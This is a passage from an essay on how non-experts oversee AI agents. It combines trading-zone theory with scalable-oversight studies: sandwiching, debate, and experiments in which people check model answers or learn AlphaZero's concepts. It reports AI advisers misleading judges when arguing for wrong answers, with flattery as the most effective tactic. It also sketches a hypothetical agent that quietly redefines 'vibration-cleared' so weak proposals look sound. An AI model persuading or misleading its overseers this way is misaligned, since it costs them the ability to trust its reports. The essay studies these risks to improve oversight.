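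Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein similarly disagreed about the electron's mass around 1905, but all accepted that the experimenter Kaufmann could test their predictions by bending the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. Abraham and Lorentz thought that the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein's theory did not depend on any such view of matter. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's prediction, Lorentz wrote that he must abandon his hypothesis and that he was at a loss ("at the end of my Latin"). Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, and later measurements contradicted Kaufmann's results.

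These physicists had agreed on which measurement mattered, and for a time it misled them. Galison accepts that local coordination doesn't guarantee that science gets closer to the truth. But a contact language does let the two sides state what each will deliver and notice when the delivery doesn't match. The mathematicians and string theorists who calculated the same quantity around 1990 could see at once that their numbers differed by a factor of more than eight. If both groups had made the same mistake, they would have had no reason to look for it.

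A contact language also leaves unchecked each side's reasons and any exceptions people dropped when they simplified their speech. In *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn (2026) discusses the extreme case of silent trade, in which two groups never meet. One leaves a pile of goods in a neutral place, the other puts a pile beside it, and they adjust the piles until both are satisfied. He concedes that even these traders must share some idea of exchange, and that trading zones may reduce the need for translation without removing it.

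Such arrangements can last a long time. Zeitlyn also cites João Pina-Cabral's work on Macao, where the Portuguese and Chinese lived together for centuries while disagreeing about what it meant when money changed hands for a child. Portuguese and Chinese commentators argued about whether this was slavery and what made a child belong to its parents. Each side thought it understood what was going on, and neither changed its view. Similarly, if the project manager and her agent have worked together smoothly for a year, that is only weak evidence that they mean the same thing by "safe".

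### Four kinds of trading zone

Some trading zones produce no new language, and people sometimes enter these zones unwillingly. In 2007 Collins and Evans, with the psychologist Michael Gorman, distinguished four types of trading zone by whether the groups cooperate or one coerces the other, and by whether their cultures merge or remain different.

| | The cultures remain different | The cultures merge |
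|---|---|---|
| The groups cooperate | Fractionated: people share certain objects or some of their talk | Inter-language: people develop a new common language |
| One group coerces the other | Enforced: the weaker group complies but keeps its own culture | Subversive: the stronger group's culture replaces the weaker group's |

Biochemistry is an inter-language zone whose contact language has become a full creole, because students can now train as biochemists from the start. In an enforced zone, the weaker group needs to understand very little. A galley slave, for example, has to know when to row but has no say in where the ship is going. An example of the subversive type is a restaurant chain whose methods drive out local ways of cooking and serving.

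A single project can also move from one type to another or contain several at once, which makes the Rad Lab hard to classify. Its physicists and engineers cooperated, but under pressure from the war and from a government that was paying for results. Most of them remained physicists or engineers, yet their shared techniques grew into microwave electronics, a field that students could enter without first learning physics or engineering.

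Boundary objects and interactional expertise both belong mainly to the fractionated type. People in the zoology museum that Star and Griesemer studied shared specimens and forms, while Collins took part in the physicists' conversations. Galison describes boundary objects as like the vocabulary of a contact language without its grammar. A collection of specimens can be useful to several professions without becoming a field of its own.

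In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star complained that people who used her concept of boundary objects had concentrated on one part of it, that different groups can interpret the same object differently. She and Griesemer had also meant the working arrangements around the object, and the way people move between a loosely defined shared version and more precise versions for their own use. This correction is useful for designing approval forms. A box for the pump's speed range does little good if the engineers never turn it into a proper test plan, or if nobody brings the results back to the form.

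Forms work best when someone can explain them. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes a political scientist, Shannon Conley, who joined a genetics laboratory for three months with no knowledge of genetics. She learned to copy DNA using a one-page sheet with a row for each sample and columns for chemical concentrations. Her mentor photographed her results as a model for others, but she had worked closely with him throughout. Being able to follow the procedure well is also different from being able to judge whether the laboratory should be using it.

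Galison and Collins disagree about what interactional expertise is. Collins treats it as command of the full practice language, while Galison treats it as a pidgin, the simplified talk that physicists use outside the laboratory, without the mathematics or the details of the apparatus. Galison stresses that such talk works well for its purpose. If he is right, a fluent outsider has learned a language that already leaves out a good deal.

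Collins's 2015 test counts somewhat against Galison here. The astronomers did worse than Collins. They had probably heard mainly the version of the subject that specialists prepare for people in neighbouring fields, so Collins had presumably learned more than that version.

### Objections to the idea

Galison argues that scientific groups can count as trading parties if they change slowly compared with what stays the same, in reply to the objection that they are never pure or stable enough. A university may begin as a seminary and become a research institution, and people still recognise it as the same university. He also accepts that the division into theorists and experimenters does not fit every period, since the nineteenth-century physicist William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) was both. A historian therefore has to show that a group's methods, values and concepts go together before treating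 it as a trading partner.

Another objection is that "language" is only a metaphor when people are exchanging diagrams and copper pipes. Galison replies that algebra, computer code and circuit diagrams have rules of combination just as English does, and he is willing to speak of wordless pidgins. This makes his claim easier to defend, but then nearly any shared drawing could count as a language. The comparison is most useful when it leads historians to look for what each side dropped, as it did with radar, and much less useful when it only renames cooperation.

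Trading partners often differ greatly in power, so critics might also object that "trade" suggests a bargain between equals. The physicists at the Rad Lab controlled the programme and had much more prestige than the radio engineers, but Galison answers that influence ran in both directions. After the war, Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, where nobody could calculate certain high-energy processes in detail. He summarised these processes in a few quantities, much as he had represented the field near a gap by an equivalent circuit, and he later said his radar work had led him to this approach.

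That is good evidence that a powerful group can learn from a weaker one, though the example of one famous physicist doesn't show how often this happens. Galison also suspects that the stronger group tends to supply a contact language's words and the weaker group its grammar. At the Rad Lab, the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the methods of calculation. Some linguists have proposed the same pattern for pidgins, but Galison says it may not be universal.

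The last objection is that everything is a mixture of something, so the term could apply anywhere. Galison agrees that it would then be useless, and says it applies only where fairly stable groups with different practices meet. He has not been very strict about this. Galison (2013) welcomed city planners' studies that borrowed the idea, including one of a dispute over parking spaces in Naples. Zeitlyn goes further and suggests treating any social group as a trading zone. That may help anthropologists avoid exaggerating how much the members of a group have in common, but the term would no longer distinguish the Rad Lab from any other social group.

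### Trading zones in later field studies

Galison drew his theory from history, where a shared language is easy to find after people have succeeded in working together. Organisational researchers have since looked for trading zones in settings he did not choose.

Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates (2006), in *Life in the Trading Zone*, observed an interactive marketing company where people from different professional communities had to coordinate quickly while their projects kept changing. The staff made their work visible to each other, presented it in forms that others could read, and kept revising and realigning it. These practices helped them work fast and adapt, but did not end their conflicts over who was responsible for what, and often caused new problems.

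In *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, Lenfle and Söderlund (2019) say the marketing study shows that a temporary team can succeed without long discussions of its members' different knowledge. They doubt that this holds for highly original projects, because much of the work at the company studied was repetitive. This distinction also seems important for overseers, since a thin shared language may be enough for the agent's fortieth, nearly identical pipe bracket but not for a pump frame that departs from the plan.

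Lenfle and Söderlund propose that a contact language develops in five phases in original projects. Managers first bring the experts together, and the experts then discover how much they disagree. A shared language emerges, people use it to get the work done, and finally it spreads beyond the project through channels such as textbooks. For radar, a handbook of Schwinger's equivalent circuits came out in 1951. The language in this model includes project schedules and prototypes as well as words.

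This is a plausible account of the Rad Lab, but it doesn't test Galison's theory, because Lenfle and Söderlund took the case from his book. They also repeat his contrasting example, a particle detector called the Time Projection Chamber, which physicists and engineers developed between 1974 and 1985. The experts worked in different places, never formed a common language and had serious problems with coordination. The project manager wrote that next time they should "build a circus tent to house everyone". That fits the theory, but the Rad Lab was also under wartime pressure, and we can't tell from two projects how much of the difference came from sharing a building.

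Gorman and colleagues describe a much smaller case from direct experience. Gorman and a materials scientist named Groves jointly supervised a master's student who wanted her work on nanotechnology to address a global problem, which no master's thesis could do. All three liked hiking, so Groves suggested they call the global problem a distant mountain and the thesis a bridge over a stream on the way there. They made heart disease the mountain and hardening of the arteries a foothill. With this language they could agree on how much the student should attempt, and she went on to test materials that might one day help researchers study blood flow.

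Groves later said that the social goal had made the science better because it kept him working on a difficult problem, and the work led to a patent application. His claim is a participant's opinion about his own project. The hiking language helped a psychologist discuss the size of the project, but nobody could have used it to decide whether two metal oxides would stick to a surface.

Contact languages can also fail or disappear. Some pidgins of Korean and English vanished when the Korean War ended, and a proposed science called neutronics never became the major field its founders expected after 1945. Galison describes a dispute over water in the Everglades in which regulators, tribes, environmentalists and farmers first quarrelled and later managed to negotiate over a limited set of recommendations. He says it would be valuable to know why some efforts succeed and others don't. The studies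 covered here don't explain the difference, so a company can't assume that an overseer and an agent will develop a good shared language just by working together.

### The pump frame as a trading zone

None of these cases involved an AI agent, so applying them to the project manager is an inference. She and her agent already have a small contact language, which includes words such as "load", "tested" and "safe", and the boxes on the company's change request. She can use it to establish that the frame will save five weeks and that a similar one carried a pump for a month.

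In this language, "tested" works rather like an equivalent circuit. It summarizes a month of work in one word and leaves out the details, which is fine if the new pump will run as the old one did. The Rad Lab's engineers could measure the real part or ask a physicist what the symbol left out, but the project manager has no engineer to ask and can't run the large pump on the frame before someone builds it.

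She could improve the language instead. The company might let the agent write "tested" only with the conditions attached. This would serve the same purpose as the two speed boxes on the change request and have the same limits. A vibration engineer would have to choose the conditions, but a day of that engineer's time could improve hundreds of later proposals.

The project manager would also need to watch where new terms come from. She has the authority to refuse, but the agent does most of the writing. Suppose it starts to describe frames as "vibration-cleared" and she picks up the phrase. Their exchanges will become quicker, and she may feel she has learned something about vibration. If she then asked the vibration engineer what a frame must pass to be "vibration-cleared", she might find that the agent had been using it for any frame that passed the stress calculation.

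## Experiments in which non-experts check AI answers

The project manager would like to know how often people in her position approve a bad proposal. Researchers have come closest to measuring this by asking people to check a language model's answers on subjects they don't know. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often participants accept wrong ones.

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4 rate the expertise of the user and the model in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. It rated the user as less expert than the model in 80 percent of them. Users of all levels tended to be more satisfied when the model wrote like an expert, but a satisfied user may still have accepted a false answer.

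### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. It uses a model that knows more about a subject than non-experts do but performs worse than specialists. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or anything they have written, and the specialists then score the result. The non-experts are in much the same position as the project manager, except that the specialists find their mistakes before any harm is done.

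*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the specialists. Four people answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that goes up to professional level. They got 57 percent right on their own and 75 percent with a chat assistant, which scored at most 66 percent by itself. Four others answered questions about short stories, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They got 49 percent right on their own and 77 percent with the assistant, which scored 67 percent by itself. Published estimates are 90 percent or more for experts on the exam questions and for readers with no time limit on the stories.

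This was encouraging in 2022, but the conditions were favorable. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which an overseer can't count on. The researchers also left out the best person in each of the two groups of five, because both had beaten the model without any help. Participants' confidence also rose faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54 to 80 percent. When the group's combined vote was at the top of the confidence scale, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

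Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these data in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the assistant, though this may simply be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect a less flattering explanation for the results, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it will work less well as models improve.

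### What reading adds

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which this strategy would be little use. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. The model answered three out of four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after about seven minutes with the model on each question. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting all its answers.

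The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers read the model's answers to 48 questions and then researched each one online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours in total. They scored 74 percent, and those who also had a model-written list of things to check scored 73 percent. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

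A little algebra shows why it is hard to improve on a good model. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability *a*. If an overseer overturns a fraction *c* of its wrong answers and a fraction *f* of its right ones, her accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is better than accepting everything only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 75 percent of the time, she has to overturn wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she overturns right ones, and if it is right 95 percent of the time, at more than 19 times the rate. The project manager also has to consider the consequences of each error, because a bad frame may do far more harm than a needless delay. She can tolerate some mistaken objections, but she still has to be better than chance at choosing what to object to.

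People with more training also struggle to replace expertise with reading. GPQA is a benchmark of specialist questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question with full access to the web and got only 34 percent, when guessing would have given them 25 percent. The questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than it would be for everyday technical questions.

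The best GPT-4 system that Rein and colleagues tested on their benchmark, GPQA, scored 39 percent. Leading models have since passed 90 percent on its hardest subset. For questions like these, sandwiching no longer works as Cotra described it, because the specialists don't reliably know more than the model.

### Hearing both sides

Besides researching an answer, people can check it by having someone argue against it. In a debate experiment, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

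Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Participants chose between two claims, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. The accuracy of people who questioned a single adviser instead stayed about the same, at 51 percent before and 49 percent after.

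The debate group started below 50 percent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken general belief about the subject. It also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve, yet it finished only eight points above chance. Pooling people's verdicts helped more, and groups reached 65 percent when Carro and colleagues gave confident people's verdicts more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

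*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. In this 2025 study, accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent after a single adviser. Among people who already held mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 percent with a single adviser, so some of them must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

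Older experiments produced much higher scores. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people got 60 percent right without help and 88 percent after reading a debate, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both human and AI debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a human debate and 74 percent after hearing one human adviser. When AI systems debated or advised, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, which is no clear difference.

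But in both of these experiments, the judges lacked information rather than expertise. The debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, and most people who read it could probably have answered the questions. The project manager, by contrast, has the whole test report, including page 31, but lacks the expertise to know which line matters.

Persuasive advisers misled judges most when no opponent was there to rebut them. In the 2023 experiment, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40 percent of the time. In the 2024 experiment, more capable AI advisers caused more mistakes when they argued for something false, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

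This suggests that the company should have a second agent argue against the steel frame, so the project manager does not have to think of every objection herself. However, the experimenters always had one debater defend the right answer. If two copies of an agent both overlooked the range of speeds, they might argue at length about the grade of steel and never mention the speeds.

In a simpler arrangement, a model criticises an answer without debating it. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) asked people with a relevant education to rate AI answers about climate change. For one test, they wrote 30 examples, each with a particular fault. At least two members of a three-person panel spotted the fault in 77 percent of cases with a critique from GPT-4 and in 60 percent without one. When working without critiques, raters who had used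 them before also reported more problems than newcomers did. They may have learned what to look for, although nobody checked whether the extra problems were real.

### When nobody reveals the answer

Most of these people met the model for the first time in the experiment. The project manager will work with her agent for months and might expect to learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation measured how much participants had come to rely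 on it.

Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation went along with the assistant 67 percent of the time if it had been right before and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Those who never saw the answers went along with it 38 percent of the time if it had been right and 48 percent if it had been wrong, and the difference was not reliable. They showed no sign of having learned to distrust an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

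In another of these experiments, people accepted an AI adviser's answer 83 percent of the time and a human adviser's 65 percent. The AI advisers of 2023 were poor at arguing for a wrong answer, so the earlier results may overstate how safe overseers are now.

The project manager may not find out that the agent was wrong until a weld cracks years later. The company could give her feedback sooner by having her judge old projects and telling her after each one how the machine had performed. A week of this would probably teach her more about when to doubt the agent than a year of approving proposals without feedback.

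### Professionals who use the same agent

Choosing between two answers is very different from approving an agent's work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to approval in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists.

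The data did not record which employees had left, and this was stated in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent would invent a substitute from the other columns and then use those same columns to predict it. For example, it might count anyone who attended few meetings as having left, and then find that people who attend few meetings leave. The resulting model would be over 90 percent accurate but give the company no information about who was going to resign. Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault.

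Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task, but their solutions were more often invalid. The more expert participants tended to break the problem into parts, question assumptions and examine the agent's output, and often ran out of time. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better.

The faulty models, like the month-long pump test, seemed to be better evidence than they were. Ma and colleagues had only 20 participants, so they offer their results as hypotheses. One worth taking seriously is that a company that judges its overseers by how many proposals they review will favour those who understand the least.

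### Who did the checking

None of these researchers placed their participants on Collins and Evans's ladder of expertise, so the levels in this table are estimates based on how they recruited people.

| Study | Level in the subject | Time to learn | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Popular understanding at most | 100 questions | The model and the revealed answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Popular understanding at most | About 7 minutes a question | The model |
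| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Popular understanding, plus some reading | About 20 minutes a question | The model's answer and the web |
| GPQA validation | Training in another field, plus some reading | Over 30 minutes a question | The web |
| Carro and colleagues | Popular understanding at most | One short debate or conversation | The model |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Ordinary readers without the text | One debate or conversation a question | The debaters or adviser |
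| Bulian and colleagues | Relevant education | A tutorial and earlier rating work | AI critiques and brief look-ups |
| Jones and colleagues | Popular understanding at most | Five conversations of up to 5 minutes | The model and, for some, the revealed answers |
| Ma and colleagues | Novices to practising data scientists | 30 minutes on the task | The agent and their own careers |

None of these experiments was designed to recruit people who can discuss a field fluently without having practised it. The closest are probably the product managers in the study by Ma and colleagues, since some may have spent years in meetings with data scientists. But the researchers measured expertise by asking about skills and experience, and did not distinguish people who had learned through conversation from those who had done the work.

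Sandwiching experiments are likely to leave out fluent outsiders, because the design needs non-experts who lack the relevant knowledge and experts who have all of it, and anyone in between blurs the comparison. Bowman and colleagues dropped their two best participants for much the same reason. The best evidence on how fluent outsiders grade technical answers is therefore still Collins's small 2015 test, in which people, not AI, wrote all the answers.

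### An experiment with fluent outsiders

A better test would have specialists, fluent outsiders, readers and novices all judge the same agent's work. Researchers could give the agent 60 finished projects involving pump supports, without telling it how the real machines had behaved. They could pick or edit its proposals so that half were sound and half had a known fault. Knowing how the machines behaved matters because specialists can share a mistake. Specialists may also disagree, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much a particular experiment should count as evidence.

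The fluent outsiders would have to pass an imitation game judged by vibration engineers and have no experience designing or testing pump supports. Technical journalists and professional machinery buyers might qualify. The readers would get a week to study the technical literature, and the novices would have the same general education but no preparation.

The faults should vary, because fluency probably helps more with some than with others. One proposal might contain an error in the stress calculation, another might include a test at only one speed, and a third might cite a paper that specialists ignore. If Collins and Evans are right, fluent outsiders should easily beat readers at spotting the second and third faults, but not the calculation error. A proposal that breaks a rule engineers have since dropped would show whose knowledge was out of date. If readers did as well as fluent outsiders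 on every fault, companies could skip the years of conversation it takes to become fluent.

Each judge would see one proposal at a time, approve or reject it, and write down the question they most wanted to ask. The agent would answer, and the judge would decide again. This would show whether a good question led to a better decision, which can't be taken for granted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts clearly agreed less with the wrong ratings, but they changed their own ratings about as rarely when the AI was wrong (21 percent of the time) as when it was right (17 percent).

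The researchers should also compare each group with a policy of approving everything, as Recchia and colleagues did. Half the proposals are faulty, which is far more than a good agent would produce, and people who expect faults look harder for them. A second round with only two or three faults in 60 would be closer to what the project manager sees at work.

Finding enough fluent outsiders would be difficult. A single outsider who caught 18 of the 30 faults would score 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Testing twenty would give a much better estimate, but people who choose to spend years talking with engineers may already be unusually curious. To test whether conversation itself helps, researchers could randomly assign novices to 100 hours of talking with vibration engineers or 100 hours of reading. One hundred hours is far less than Collins's ten years, so a poor result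 wouldn't prove that fluency is useless, but a company could still learn what to expect from an amount of training it might pay for.

### Criteria written by specialists

A company could instead leave the project manager's expertise as it is and have specialists set out what to check. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a way to do this for AI answers about the news. They interview senior experts about particular AI outputs and turn the recurring reasoning into written standards. Other experts apply these standards to a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an automated judge until its labels match the experts'.

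Two experts who had not helped to write the standards agreed well on what type of source an answer cited. They scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral. The automated judge also agreed well with the experts on which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a similar scale. Two AI coding agents that had written their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03.

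That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the coding agents never saw the experts' labels or their definition of a bad source. It shows that a model can't easily guess what experts want, but not that the interviews made the difference. Goldfarb and colleagues also work for Forum AI, the company developing the method. They acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have set different standards, and that each new field needs its own. A rule about which news outlets a government controls is also surely easier to write than one about when to worry about resonance.

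The interviews may still be the most useful part for a pump company. A vibration engineer asked to design a form might forget to include the test speed. If the company showed her the steel-frame proposal instead, she might reject it within a minute and mention the speed when asked why. Fifty such conversations would probably produce a better list than an afternoon spent designing a form. The company would have to repeat some of them every year or two to keep the list up to date.

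An automated judge could apply the list to every proposal and send the doubtful ones to an engineer. But such judges also make confident mistakes, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns against relying on any of them alone for important decisions. The engineer should therefore also check a random sample of the proposals that the judge passed with high confidence, since the project manager is unlikely to question those herself.

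## Experiments in teaching people the concepts an AI system uses

The non-experts in these experiments lacked knowledge that specialists had, but an agent may also rely on something no specialist knows. Suppose the pump company's agent has learned from the vibration records of ten thousand machines to sort frames by a pattern that predicts cracking fairly well, but that engineers have no name for. The agent recommends approving the steel frame because it belongs to a group that has seldom cracked. The project manager can't ask the vibration engineer what to make of this, because the engineer has never come across the pattern either.

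In Collins and Evans's account, an outsider becomes fluent by learning from a community that practises something and talks about it. When only an AI system uses a concept, no such community exists, so people can't learn the concept from one. Somebody would first have to extract it from the system and then find a person who could learn it. Researchers have tried this with chess.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

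AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version 2023) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack. Their example of such an idea is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a related program, played in a 2016 game of Go, which surprised its opponent Lee Sedol and the commentators.

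Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they assume that the network represents it as a simple pattern in the numbers it computes for each position. To find one, they used the fact that AlphaZero's search also explores lines of play that it goes on to reject. They took a preferred line and an inferior one and recorded the network's internal numbers after each move. Then they looked for a list of weights, *v*, that would give the preferred line the higher score all the way along:

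minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred and inferior lines. The score *v* · *z* is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight. ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the pattern depends on only a few of the network's numbers. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful answer must put the preferred line ahead by some margin. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which made *v* less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

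This produces an unnamed list of numerical weights. To find out what concept they represented, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's choice from an inferior line. Each position, with AlphaZero's line as the solution, is a chess puzzle that illustrates the concept.

### Choosing which concepts to teach

Many of the concepts that Schut and colleagues found were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position. They concentrated on ideas AlphaZero had learned late. They compared two versions of the program that differed by 75 points in Elo, the usual rating of chess strength, and used positions where the two preferred different moves.

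The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's puzzles. They trained this version to imitate the finished program on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

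The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and derived a set of building blocks for the patterns each group of games produced. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's blocks gave the smaller error no matter how many blocks they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both tests.

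The novelty test measures what appears in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people know, because players may understand an idea but rarely use it. But it doesn't rely on whether a concept sounds new in English, which Schut and colleagues thought would be misleading because any description has to use words already associated with older ideas.

The grandmasters studied concepts that were selected because another program had learned them easily. An agent's decision about a pump frame might depend on a pattern that would have failed that test, and its overseer can't review only the decisions that rest on teachable patterns.

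### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were four current or former world champions, ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or final stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

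| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lessons and 47 percent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. This seemingly pointless detour works because the pawn's move exposes Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still come out better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

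All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lesson had done nothing and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3 if eight rises, three ties and two falls average 0.85. The gain would still probably be real, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

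It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. Schut and colleagues trained the machine pupil on random positions as a comparison, but they had no comparison for the grandmasters, who might have improved simply because seeing a few of AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players whose profession involves looking for unobvious ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. Giving other grandmasters a lesson made of unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have been a fairly simple test, though it would have been difficult to recruit more world champions.

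### What the grandmasters could do afterwards

If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned to use the concepts at least some of the time, but it is less clear that they learned to talk about them. Nobody named the concepts for them or told them which puzzles belonged to which concept, and Schut and colleagues say they used puzzles to avoid needing a common language. The players wrote down their thoughts, and one explained in detail why a quiet queen move was useful and why the pawn advance that followed it was "not natural", but these were comments on particular positions in ordinary chess language. Schut and colleagues discuss two puzzles from the same concept and say it may not be obvious what they have in common.

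This is almost the reverse of interactional expertise. Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors but couldn't build one, while the grandmasters could sometimes play the right move without having a word for the idea behind it. They also learned the concept without a community that already held it. That doesn't really count against Collins and Evans, because the grandmasters had spent their lives in the chess community and were adding a little to the contributory expertise they already had. Someone without relevant expertise, such as an accountant shown forty vibration records with the agent's verdicts, would probably learn nothing from them.

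The study did not test whether the grandmasters could judge a claim made with a concept, which an overseer needs to be able to do. Researchers could test this by showing a player a plan, saying that it uses the same idea as four earlier puzzles, and asking whether it is sound. Some of the plans would have to look right but be wrong, because someone who can find a good move half the time might not be able to spot a bad one that resembles it.

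Chess also makes it easy to check who is right. AlphaZero is so much stronger than people that agreeing with it is a good sign that a player is right, and a player who learns something from it should win more games. When the agent's assessment of a pump frame differs from the vibration engineer's, however, the agent may have found something new or made a mistake. If the engineer learned to agree with the agent, the company still wouldn't know which.

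A human community could form around a machine's ideas. Chess players had already studied AlphaZero's games in a book, *Game Changer*, and researchers have begun to ask whether people are adopting its ideas. If grandmasters started to argue about the bishop detour, named it and taught it to their students, an outsider could learn to talk about it by spending time with them. The project manager could learn to talk about the agent's pattern in the same way if vibration engineers took it up.

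### Words for machine concepts

Naming a concept might speed this up. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems divide up the world differently and need new words, or neologisms, for each other's concepts. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" because they play, watch and discuss games together. Without those words, they would have to describe each idea at length every time.

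Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that a new word can keep people from reading their own ideas into a machine. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single value in a network that rose and fell with how positive a text was. The name suggests that the network had the human concept of sentiment. The three researchers would write it as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has worked out yet. The project manager could do something similar with "safe". If the agent's reports used "agent-safe" until an engineer had checked what the term covered, she might be slower to assume that it meant what she means by "safe".

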